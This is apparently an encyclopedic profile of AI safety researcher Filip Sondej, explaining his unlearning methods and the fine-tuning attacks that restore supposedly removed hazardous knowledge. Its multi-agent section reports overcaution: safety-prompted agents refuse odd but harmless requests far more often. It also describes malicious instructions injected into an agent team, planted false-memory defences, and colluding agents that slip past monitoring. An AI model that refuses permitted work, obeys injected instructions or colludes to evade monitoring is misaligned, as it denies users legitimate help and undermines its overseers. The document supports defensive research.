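# Filip Sondej: AI safety researcher working on unlearning in language models

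## From cognitive science in Kraków to AI safety

Filip Sondej is an AI safety researcher on the staff list of the Cognitive Science department at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland. He works on unlearning, which is changing a trained language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to remove specific knowledge, skills or tendencies, such as deceptiveness. Between June 2025 and June 2026, he and his co-authors published three unlearning methods: MUDMAN, CIR and RepSelect.

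When Sondej took up unlearning, several groups had already shown that a little further training brings supposedly deleted knowledge back. His papers are worth reading mainly because they offer an explanation of this failure and methods for preventing it. The problem is most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi point out in *RepSelect* (2026) that a developer cannot patch a shallow edit once the weights are public.

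### What unlearning is and how researchers test it

Language models learn dangerous material from the web text they train on, including facts useful to bioterrorists and cybercriminals. Developers usually respond with safety training, which steers the model away from harmful answers. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that such training leaves the capability in the weights and only teaches the model not to use it. A cleverly worded prompt or fine-tuning (further training) on harmless data can then bring it out again. Unlearning aims to remove the capability altogether.

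An unlearning run needs two collections of text: a forget set, which contains what the model should forget, and a retain set, on which its performance should stay the same. The retain set is usually harmless text from the same field, such as ordinary biology when the forget set is about dangerous pathogens. One of the simplest methods, Gradient Difference, uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. It changes the weights in small steps to lower *loss on the retain set minus loss on the forget set*. This makes predictions worse on the forget set and should keep them steady on the retain set. In practice, it also weakens other abilities. Sondej and his co-authors call this disruption and track it on passages from Wikipedia.

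A low score straight after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it may still be in the weights. To check, the experimenter uses a fine-tuning attack, or relearning, acting as an adversary who trains the unlearned model further to see whether the lost answers return. Sondej and Yang follow a 2024 design by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, in which the adversary trains on different facts from those in the final test. If retraining on one set of biological facts restores answers about another, independent set, those answers must still have been in the model, because the retraining cannot have supplied them.

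In the biology experiments in *RepSelect*, the forget set holds 567 short texts, three for each of 189 questions. The adversary trains on 282 texts, and the score comes from 95 questions on which the adversary never trains. Sondej and colleagues record the worst result over ten passes through the adversary's data, as if the adversary had known when to stop. Unlearning counts as robust if its effect survives the attack. The experiments don't cover an adversary who already has the dangerous facts and teaches them to the model. Sondej and Yang consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the whole unlearning dataset. That seems fair for a hobbyist with a downloaded model, but less so for a well-funded group with its own experts.

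Most of the dangerous facts in these experiments come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge, and Sondej uses the biological and cyber parts. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Successful unlearning lowers a model's accuracy towards that level, and robust unlearning keeps it there after the attack.

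Sondej and Yang document some of the benchmark's flaws. They cut it to 144 biological and 203 cyber questions, dropping those with long, convoluted answers and those on which their main test model, Llama-3.1-8B, already did worse than chance. They suspect that a test-taker can guess some of the remaining answers without knowing the subject. Among the cyber questions on which the attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. That comparison covers only 28 questions, so it is only a hint. Multiple choice also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is less dangerous than being able to produce it. One training objective they tried strongly prevented the model from recalling harmful answers but left it able to pick them from a list. In *RepSelect*, the main measure is the probability the model assigns to the correct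 answer.

### Robots and brain recordings

Filip Sondej studied cognitive science and computer science, according to his staff page at Jagiellonian University. His early publications draw on both fields. An online computer science bibliography lists at least seven papers from 2019 to 2025 under his name.

The oldest is a 2019 conference paper on trust between children and robots. Sondej was the fourth of eleven authors and listed his affiliation as the AGH University of Science and Technology, also in Kraków. About a hundred kindergartners danced, drew and talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot roughly their height, while a researcher sitting behind them typed its answers. The children moved closer to the robot during the sessions, which the team took as a sign of growing trust and interest. A staged breakdown hardly bothered them. Distance is a rough measure here, since the adults sometimes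 moved children back for fear that they would damage the robot.

He next studied the brain's response to mistakes. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on which symptoms of anxiety go with changes in that response. For *A Machine Learning Study of Anxiety-related Symptoms and Error-related Brain Activity* (2024), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, Grabowska, Sondej and Senderecka, all of Jagiellonian University, collected 16 anxiety scores and recordings of electrical brain activity from 171 people. They used machine learning to find the symptoms most central to an elevated response and to estimate how well such findings generalise. A related paper on how people differ in the brain activity that accompanies their adjustment after a response followed in *NeuroImage* in 2025. Sondej's staff page also lists a grant from Poland's National Science Centre for a neurophysiological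 project on indecision and cognitive control, but doesn't specify his role.

### Safety in groups of AI agents

According to the same staff page, Sondej then spent "the past few years" on multi-agent AI safety, the study of what goes wrong when several AI systems work together. The main published result is *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the AAAI conference in February 2025. Sondej shares first authorship with Pierre Peigné and Mikołaj Kniejski, and worked on the method, experiments, formal analysis and writing. The idea came out of a workshop involving the research organisation Apart Research and TU Delft, and OpenAI funded the research through a grant programme.

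The team simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents with different roles. Early in each run, they sent a malicious instruction to one agent and checked whether the group carried it out. They measured robustness as the share of runs in which the group did not carry out the instruction. They compared four defences on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with 36 runs for each combination of defence and model.

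Two of the defences were safety instructions in the agent's standing prompt. The passive version told the agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told it to counteract their spread. The other two defences, which the team called vaccines, were false memories planted at the start. In these memories, the agent had already received a malicious message and either refused it (passive) or refused it and alerted the other agents (active).

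To test whether the defences made agents less willing to comply with harmless requests, the team gave agents odd but harmless requests in the middle of their work and counted how often they complied. The experiment had 5,400 trials. The averages across the five models were as follows.

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation with odd but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
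| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

So the "tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation caused by safety instructions. It was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Either kind of instruction raised its robustness from 80.6% to 100%, but its cooperation fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and 16.7% with active ones. Vaccines caused no measurable loss of cooperation. The differences in robustness between most of the defences are small compared with error margins of two to three points, so the case for vaccines rests mainly on the cooperation results. Not every defence helped every model. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less robust, and GPT-4o mini failed in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

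Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one laboratory, one kind of harm and only simple attacks and defences, and that willingness to go along with odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues again found trade-offs between security and performance with *ORBIT* (2026), a later, broader evaluation framework that shares an author with the AAAI paper. None of the four defences they tested worked against every threat. Monitoring each action cut a compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points on a coding task but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded.

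### Suppression or removal

Sondej's other large collaboration of this period led more directly to his work on unlearning. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) examines how safety training changes a model internally. Yushi Yang of the University of Oxford headed the study, and Sondej is second of the five authors on the current version, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025. The first version was titled *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*.

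Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of safety training. It uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one that people prefer and one that they do not, and adjusts the model's weights so that the preferred continuation becomes more likely relative to the other than it was in the original model. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed that DPO makes models less abusive by damping a few "toxic neurons". Neurons here are units in the model's MLP layers, which are thought to store much of its knowledge. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector *v* by an activation *m* that depends on the input, and the layer adds the sum of these products to the model's internal state. A toxic neuron's vector points towards toxic language.

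To test the proposal, Yang's team first trained a simple classifier on about 560,000 labelled comments to find the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, and picked the 256 neurons best aligned with it. Then they took the original model, set the activations of those neurons to their values after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If toxic neurons were the mechanism, this should have reproduced most of DPO's drop in toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts. It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Lee co-authored the study, which found his earlier account incomplete.

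The rest of the effect comes from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, a little over half of them contribute less to toxicity and the others contribute more, which leaves a modest net reduction. When the team transplanted every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, they reproduced most of DPO's effect or exceeded it. In Llama the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 under DPO itself, and in Mistral the transplant reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Some of that agreement is expected, since the team chose the neurons because they had moved away from toxicity.

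DPO barely changed the neurons' vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before and after training (1 means the same direction). Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disturbances anywhere in the network might reactivate them. That would mean DPO suppresses capabilities, whereas unlearning aims to remove them. Their experiments locate the change but don't measure how quickly retraining reverses it, so they infer the fragility from the size and spread of the shifts. A fine-tuning attack would test this directly.

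### The move to unlearning

Sondej was already working on unlearning before the AAAI paper appeared. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report that Sondej, Yang and Marcel Windys posted on 27 June 2025, describes eight months of work and hundreds of small experiments, which puts the start in about October 2024. The MUDMAN paper, by the same three and Kniejski from the multi-agent project, also came out in June 2025. Sondej and Yang published CIR in September 2025. Adam Mahdi of Oxford, a co-author of the DPO study, joined them for *RepSelect*, which the computational linguistics conference EACL has accepted for 2027.

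Yang is the most frequent of these collaborators and a co-author on all three methods. She and Sondej contributed equally to *RepSelect*. He conceived the project, developed the method and ran the fine-tuning attacks, while she developed the analysis of the model's internal representations, tested the model's general capabilities and led the writing. Mahdi advised the project. The acknowledgements include Fabien Roger, who developed with Deeb the test that set the standard for Sondej's methods.

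Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, funded Sondej's work on CIR with a grant. For *RepSelect* he acknowledges Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since November 2025. Both papers used computing time from PLGrid, Poland's high-performance computing infrastructure, under the same computing grant.

His current position is not entirely clear. The CIR paper lists him under Jagiellonian University, but *RepSelect*, his newest paper, lists him as "Independent". The department still lists him, without a job title. Another of the university's staff pages puts "mgr", the Polish title for a master's degree, before his name. In his profile on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, Sondej says he works on unlearning and is also interested in AI welfare, conflict between AI systems, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects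 how it actually reaches its answers. Neither the profile nor the staff pages explain why he went into AI safety.

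## Blocking weight changes that damage other abilities

Most unlearning methods damage a model's other abilities and then try to repair them with further training on the retain set. In June 2025, Sondej and his co-authors argued for avoiding the damage instead. In their progress report, they write that unlearning should be like "a precise surgery rather than a lobotomy". Pre-training, which can cost millions of dollars, has already brought the weights close to their best values, so a careless change is expensive to reverse. The repair is also likely to be incomplete, because training on a retain set does not catch everything that unlearning broke.

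They suggest from intuition that repairing damage has a drawback, but they don't measure it directly. Instead, they measure whether a method that blocks harmful weight changes resists fine-tuning attacks better than one that relies on repair.

### How MUDMAN works

The method, MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization), works with gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which a loss would rise if that weight increased. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

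At regular intervals, the algorithm makes a fresh copy of the main model. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, call this copy the adversary, because its training imitates an attacker's. Each loop then runs as follows:

1. Compute the main model's gradient on a batch of retain text and blend it into a running average of earlier retain gradients, the accumulator. Use the accumulator to move the main model a step towards lower retain loss.
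2. Train the adversary for one step on a batch from the forget set, so that it gets better at the unwanted material.
3. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary. In the simplest version, this is the gradient of the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, so that following it makes predictions worse.
4. Normalise the unlearning gradient, dividing it by its overall length so that every step has the same strength.
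5. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the accumulator's entry for the same weight.
6. Apply what remains to the main model.

The fifth step, Disruption Masking, is the main new idea. It changes a weight only if the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign, so that a change that serves unlearning also lowers retain loss. The algorithm drops the other changes, roughly half of them, because they would raise retain loss. MUDMAN still trains on the retain set in every loop to repair damage, but the mask should leave less to repair.

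For example, a model with only two weights might have an unlearning gradient of (3, −4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, −0.8), and an accumulator of (0.1, 0.2). The first entries are both positive, so the mask keeps 0.6. The second entries have opposite signs, so the mask replaces −0.8 with 0, leaving (0.6, 0).

The algorithm multiplies this by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. For small steps, the change in retain loss is minus the learning rate times the sum of the products of matching entries. Without the mask, that sum is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.10, so retain loss rises by 0.10 times the learning rate. With the mask, the sum is 0.06, so retain loss falls by 0.06 times the learning rate.

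A-GEM is an older technique from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. It removes only the part of the gradient that points along the retain gradient. In this example, that leaves (0.8, −0.4). The table compares the three steps, with all changes in multiples of the learning rate.

| Step | Direction | Change in retain loss | Change in the adversary's unlearning loss |
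|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | (0.6, −0.8) | +0.10 | −5.0 |
| A-GEM | (0.8, −0.4) | 0 | −4.0 |
| Disruption Masking | (0.6, 0) | −0.06 | −1.8 |

Masking is the most cautious of the three and makes the least progress per step. It can still give the best overall result if it allows many more steps before the model is noticeably damaged. In experiments by Sondej and colleagues, A-GEM helped, but less than masking.

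The abstract of the MUDMAN paper makes the stronger claim that masking makes all updates non-disruptive. That holds only for small steps, and only to the extent that the accumulator reflects everything worth keeping. The accumulator averages over sampled text, so a change's benefit on one passage can offset its harm on another in the average. Damage to an ability missing from the retain set doesn't show up in the accumulator.

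### Why MUDMAN needs an adversary

Training a copy to improve the original is a form of meta-learning. Several earlier unlearning methods used it, including TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024 to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. Sondej and colleagues found no existing explanation of why it helps, so they proposed that ordinary unlearning quickly makes the harmful circuits (groups of weights that work together) dormant. Backpropagation, which computes gradients, can't locate a circuit that no longer affects the output, so unlearning stalls with the circuit still intact. Training the copy on the forget set reactivates the circuit, so backpropagation can locate it again.

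Standard meta-learning trains several adversaries in an inner loop before each update of the main model. MUDMAN trains a single adversary for longer and alternates its updates with the main model's, which worked better in early trials.

The algorithm also restricts its changes to the first layer of each MLP block, which controls which of the block's neurons become active. In the two larger models, which have a more complicated MLP design, it changes only the "gate" matrix. Changes to the MLP's last layer, or to the attention matrices that determine which earlier words the model draws on, damaged general performance a great deal and contributed little to unlearning. The suggested reason is that only the first layer can switch a neuron off. Once a neuron is off, backpropagation can't change the weights going into or out of it, so an attacker's training can't revive it.

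These two explanations are hard to reconcile. In one, a silent circuit is a problem because retraining reactivates it, while in the other, a silent neuron is safe because retraining can't reactivate it. Both could be true of different parts of the network, but none of the experiments distinguishes between them. Sondej and colleagues leave open whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

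### The experiments

The team tested three small models: Pythia with 14 million parameters (weights), SmolLM with 135 million and Llama-3.2 with 1 billion. They tried to make the models unlearn how to write Python and, separately, biology. For Python, the forget set was a collection of Python functions, with comments removed so that the model would not unlearn English, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. Python is harmless, but the loss on code gives a clear signal for comparing methods. For biology, the forget set was molecular biology texts from the Pile, a large public corpus, and the retain set was the rest of the Pile.

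Unlearning methods are sensitive to settings such as learning rates, so a method can easily outperform another that is badly tuned. To make the comparison fair, the team ran a separate automated search for each method, with between 300 and 800 trials. In each trial, they applied a fixed amount of unlearning, then a fixed amount of relearning, and then scored the result. They rejected any trial in which retain loss rose by more than 0.05.

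They also measured accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions, but only for the Llama model, because the two smaller ones did no better than guessing. For this test, they allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, excluding its biology and health questions. They also paused unlearning whenever retain loss passed the 0.05 limit and rejected trials where it went above 0.1. With the same relearning but no unlearning, the model scored 43.5% on WMDP-Bio. Guessing gives 25%, so even perfect unlearning could have lowered the score by only about 18 points.

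The team then removed MUDMAN's components one at a time. Masking made by far the largest difference and accounted for most of the lead over TAR, both on the WMDP questions and on the two forget sets. This is the best evidence for the June 2025 claim, because the version without masking still trained on the retain set, so it relied on repair alone. But the trials used little compute, with 480 passes of unlearning for WMDP and no more than 300 for the others, and a developer with far more computing power could do more repair.

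Meta-learning and normalisation both helped on WMDP and usually helped in the other experiments. In some combinations of model and task, however, the method did slightly better without one of them, though not significantly. The paper's conclusion that each component significantly improves robustness across datasets and models is therefore too strong for these two.

Gradients shrink late in a run, which slows unlearning, and normalising them keeps the pace constant. The clearest numbers for normalisation come from a separate test on the smallest model. After relearning, the loss on Python was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it. The model typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 120 without normalisation and 1 in 5,000 with it. Two other ways of normalising reached a loss of about 7.6, and the differences among the three are not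 clear-cut.

In all these comparisons, each score is an average over the last 30 to 60 successful trials of one search, when the search has usually settled on similar settings. The error margins show only how much those trials varied, so they may be smaller than the variation between complete searches.

### The 40% gain over TAR

According to the abstract, MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. Sondej and colleagues don't say anywhere in the paper what the 40% measures, or for which model or task. It could refer to the loss after relearning or to the fall in WMDP accuracy. The progress report and the abstract of the version listed for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, also titled *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, repeat the figure without defining it.

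The comparison also used a modified version of TAR. The team left out its first stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget set, and rewrote the rest to use a single training loop like their own. They wanted to compare single algorithms rather than sequences of them, which is reasonable for testing whether masking improves meta-learning. But the result doesn't show that MUDMAN beats TAR as its developers designed it.

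### What failed

Before developing MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues tried dozens of other ideas. Nearly all raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning usually brought it straight back down. The team published the failures so others would not repeat them.

Some ideas aimed to make relearning impossible. A weight's update depends on the signal coming into it and the error signal coming back, so if either is zero, the weight doesn't change. The team tried to suppress the incoming signals, to turn weights so that the returning error signal would not reach them, and to make error signals cancel. More ordinary methods that just used backpropagation worked better than all of these.

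Directly deleting the responsible parts also didn't work well enough. The team removed neurons that were active on the forget set and quiet on the retain set. Removing individual weights worked "dramatically better" than removing whole neurons, which suggested that neurons are too coarse a target. But backpropagation was still better at finding where to intervene.

The team also worried that unlearning might only strengthen other answers rather than remove the unwanted one, so they tried allowing only changes that shrank weights or activity. This did not work. A loss that lowers the correct token's score relative to the average score of all tokens sometimes beat the standard losses but was unreliable across datasets.

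The attempts at selectivity went best, and several partly worked. To reduce cancelling in the accumulator, one variant counted every harmful effect on retained text and ignored or discounted the helpful ones, but it performed worse than the simpler sign rule. Another ranked weights by how much they mattered for the forget set and how little for the retain set, and changed only the top share. The best share was about half, roughly what the sign rule selects without tuning. Averaging the unlearning gradients over many batches did not help, although averaging the retain gradients is part of the final method. Sondej and colleagues conclude that the algorithm must accurately identify which weight changes would hurt retained abilities, but can be less exact about which weights carry the unwanted skill.

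One partly successful experiment supports the idea of dormant circuits. The team located the unwanted circuit once, in the original model, and kept trying to disable it without using an adversary. At first this worked about as well as full meta-learning, but later the stored information about the circuit seemed to go out of date. This is roughly what one would expect if the adversary helps by keeping the circuit detectable.

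The team tested most of these ideas only on the 14-million-parameter model with Python as the target, and often without meta-learning. They warn that they may have missed combinations that work.

### Roger's objections

The most detailed public criticism is a comment under the progress report on LessWrong. Fabien Roger almost certainly wrote it, since Sondej mentions "your paper with Aghyad Deeb" in his reply and Roger was Deeb's only co-author. The commenter liked the list of negative results and the focus on scores after relearning, but doubted several parts of the evidence.

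He found the drop in WMDP accuracy surprisingly small for a model whose loss on the biology texts had risen by about 0.3. Sondej agreed that it was "underwhelming". He blamed the method, which he thought was still not selective enough, and the forget set, since general molecular biology overlaps little with the WMDP questions. He added that a newer technique, which became CIR, was already doing much better with a better-targeted forget set.

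Roger also objected to a plot that compares ordinary unlearning with Disruption Masking. In the ordinary run, retain loss rises so much that the model would be nearly useless, and he suspected that better settings would have prevented most of the rise. Sondej replied that the plot was separate from the main experiments and that he had deliberately used fast training to make the difference visible. A slower run would have limited the rise in retain loss better, though not perfectly, and would have taken much longer. He conceded that readers might conclude from the plot that ordinary unlearning always does this much damage. He suggested it would be fairer to say that masking achieves the same unlearning with the same damage but less computation.

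Roger's objection to meta-learning has the widest consequences. He sees a pattern in which such methods are weak against attacks they weren't trained against. MUDMAN is trained and tested against very similar attacks, since the adversary trains on the forget set and the final attack is more training on the same kind of text. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try jailbreaks or other ways of extracting the knowledge. Sondej replied that meta-learning had seemed fairly general in his experiments, though he hadn't checked this rigorously, and that he was now getting good results without it.

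Roger also wanted to see relearning curves, because a method can look robust under a short attack when a longer one would break it. The attack in the WMDP experiment lasted 240 passes. Sondej promised curves in the next paper, along with Deeb and Roger's attack with unrelated facts, run until recovery levels off. Until someone runs that test on MUDMAN, its results show only that relearning is slower, which is weaker than the "irreversible unlearning" the paper aims for.

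For high-stakes uses, Roger expected more from UNDO, which adds random noise to an unlearned model's weights and then trains the model to imitate the outputs it gave before the noise was added. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* introduced UNDO, but in a discussion of that paper Roger called its results underwhelming too. He guessed that more carefully placed noise would work better. Sondej "fully agreed" and said that more selective updates had been more fruitful than anything else he had tried.

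### Later uses of the sign rule

Other groups have since published similar filters. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) presents SAGO, which also compares the forget and retain gradients weight by weight and suppresses the forget gradient wherever the two conflict. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) describes an optional refinement that applies a sign test to combinations of weights. The refinement keeps the part of the forget gradient that doesn't affect retain loss, plus the components that would lower that loss.

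In the CIR paper, Sondej and Yang kept the normalisation but replaced the mask. Their tests on single facts showed that filtering weight by weight reduces the damage considerably but not completely, because the retain examples used to build the mask never match the real damage exactly. They found that the damage runs in stripes along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix, and that its exact position within a stripe shifts from one fact to another. A mask that judges each weight separately therefore misses many of the harmful changes. They did not compare CIR with MUDMAN, so how much CIR improves on it is unknown.

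## Filtering out what harmful and harmless knowledge share

CIR is based on an explanation of why fine-tuning attacks work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) reports recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods under the Deeb and Roger attack, which retrains a model on facts other than those in the test.

In September 2025, Sondej and Yang argued that ordinary unlearning mainly damages general representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode broad concepts such as "virus". Harmful and harmless knowledge both depend on these, so the model gets the harmful questions wrong but also loses some of its other abilities. The attacker's texts use the same representations, so training on them repairs the damage and the model can answer the harmful questions again.

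### Evidence of shared damage

A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact, but also by forgetting what a capital is or that an answer should follow "is". Sondej and Yang computed the weight changes that would unlearn this sentence in Llama-3.2-1B and compared them with the changes that would unlearn other sentences. For "The capital of Spain is Madrid", the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 84%.

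In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues describe this as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris. They compared only the directions of two gradients, without any training, so the figure predicts the effect of a small first step. If the two gradients are equally long, a step that raises the loss on Paris by 1 unit raises the loss on Madrid by about 0.84. Over a full training run, the spillover could be larger or smaller.

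The overlap depends heavily on wording. Facts such as "Salt contains sodium" overlapped with the Paris sentence by about 10%. The same fact about Paris overlapped by 54% in German and 48% in Spanish, but by 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. A developer who unlearns a fact in English may therefore have to unlearn it again in other languages.

To connect this damage with the success of attacks, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times, with the same fine-tuning attack after each run. They recorded accuracy on the WMDP questions when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack usually reversed any further drop in accuracy, but it didn't raise accuracy above the recorded level. Deeb and Roger had allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%, which would explain why almost none of their unlearning lasted.

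Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value at which the pattern held. Because the threshold was fitted to 50 runs, it needs to be tested on new ones. The pattern also shows only that damage and reversibility are correlated, which doesn't establish that repairing the shared representations brings the facts back.

### How CIR works

CIR replaces Disruption Masking, which misses part of the damage because the damage runs along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. For the Paris sentence, Sondej and Yang compared the damage to the Madrid fact with the useful effect on a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris". Masking single weights left damage equal to 33% of the useful effect, while masking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%.

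The stripes come from how training computes weight updates. For each token, a weight matrix receives a list of numbers called the activation. Backpropagation then produces a second list, the output gradient, which measures how each of the matrix's outputs affects the loss. The update for each weight is the product of one number from each list, so an activation entry that many facts share affects a whole column of the matrix, and a shared gradient entry affects a whole row.

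CIR cleans the two lists before multiplying them:

1. Run the model on the forget set and record the activations and output gradients at each MLP module.
2. Compute the mean of the activations and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Do the same for the gradients.
3. On the next pass through the forget set, remove from each activation its part along the mean and the leading components. Do the same for each gradient.
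4. Multiply what remains to get the update, and apply it.
5. Optionally, train on a batch from the retain set. After each pass, recompute the mean and components, because they drift as the weights change.

Removing the part of a vector *a* along a direction *v* of length 1 means replacing *a* with *a − (a·v)v*. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from activations and 36 from gradients, though any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. They assume that what many texts share is irrelevant to the particular fact.

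For example, suppose a matrix has three inputs and two outputs, the activation is (3, 4, 1), and the gradient is (2, 1). The activations' mean points along the first axis, and their leading component points along the second. The gradients' mean points along the first axis.

| | Activation | Gradient | Update, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 1) | (6, 8, 2) and (3, 4, 1) |
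| CIR | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |

The ordinary update changes six weights and the CIR update changes one. In a real model, the common directions rarely line up with single entries, because each entry helps encode several concepts. If the only common direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing it would turn an activation of (4, 3, 1) into (1.12, −0.84, 1). Deleting the first two entries instead would also remove the specific information they carry.

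CIR works with any unlearning loss, but Sondej and Yang designed a new one for it. They started from Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method that changes the direction of the model's internal activity on harmful text by lowering its cosine similarity to the original activity. The method acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Adding a large random vector to the activity also lowers cosine similarity, but can damage the model.

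The new loss uses each MLP's output before it is added to the running total. It takes the dot product of the current and original outputs, sets negative values to zero, and divides by the average squared length of the original outputs so that later layers, whose outputs are larger, don't dominate. Minimising the loss removes the original output without rewarding the model for adding something else.

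Tuning runs on the cyber questions show the separate effects of the filter and the loss. With changes in layers 6 to 12 and no retain training, accuracy after the attack was 57.2% for Circuit Breakers, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with CIR and the new loss. The filter therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

### The first test

For the main comparison, Sondej and Yang used 112 biology and 165 cyber questions that they had kept out of development. They unlearned all of the facts they tested from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained it on 80% of them for 100 passes, and tested it on the other 20%. They stopped CIR once loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither baseline (Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference) lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang retuned both with a 3% limit.

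CIR still reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the better baseline did in biology and 30 times as much in cyber. It took 2.2 seconds per biology fact and 1.2 per cyber fact on one A100 graphics processor.

The ratios are less precise than they look because the baselines' reductions were close to zero, so a shift of a fraction of a point would change the ratios a lot. In the abstract listed for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Sondej and Yang report ratios of 30 and 6 instead. Each method also had only five tuning runs, and a fifth of the held-out questions is about 22 in biology and 33 in cyber.

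Retain training also mattered more than one would expect from the argument for avoiding damage. Without it, at the same 0.1% limit, accuracy after the attack was 51% in biology and 41% in cyber. Adding it brought the biology result close to what Sondej and Yang consider ideal.

They acknowledge that making a model safe would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than the few hundred they tested, and that some of the questions can be answered by guessing. Suitable data is also scarce, because existing collections of hazardous biology and cyber texts are mostly harmless material, and a purer collection would take experts a lot of work and be dangerous to publish. For their own forget set, they had GPT-4.1 write short sentences containing little besides the harmful fact, which greatly reduced the damage. They used three sentences per question because using more made unlearning worse.

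### Independent tests in 2026

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR as a baseline for their own method, using Llama-3.1-8B and the Deeb and Roger attack. They used the WMDP questions and Years, a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. The table shows accuracy after the attack, in percent.

| Questions | Original model | MLP loss alone | MLP loss with CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
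| WMDP-Bio | 64.0 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Years | 68.4 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

This is better evidence for CIR than the 80-fold figure. In biology, accuracy fell by 34 points with the filter and 5 points without it. The filter also reduced the damage, as loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1% with it and 36% without it. Cyber knowledge was harder to remove permanently. Accuracy with CIR rose from 20.2% to 37.2% during the attack.

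How well the filter works depends on the loss used with it. Xiao and colleagues also combined it with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activity on harmful texts towards a random direction. With RMU, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by only 2 points in biology and 4 in cyber, but by 27 on Years.

Xiao's team also criticised the reasoning behind CIR. They pointed out that Sondej and Yang didn't measure which changes in the representations an attack reverses, and that CIR doesn't necessarily follow from their explanation. Xiao's team took those measurements, and the results supported the explanation. Unlearning mostly changed the leading components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes, while changes to minor components lasted better. The team's own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the leading components from the loss itself. Adding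 MCU to CIR improved the result on all three sets of questions, so CIR alone had left some recoverable knowledge.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether sharing causes the damage. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how much biology shared with other subjects, then unlearned biology from each. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least sharing suffered about a quarter of the damage under two unlearning methods and about three quarters under a third, where the differences were within the margin of error. The training may also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers didn't try to bring the biology back, so their experiment supports the account of damage but doesn't test the account of recovery.

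### RepSelect

RepSelect, from June 2026, is the latest stage of this work. It still filters out common directions but changes most of the rest.

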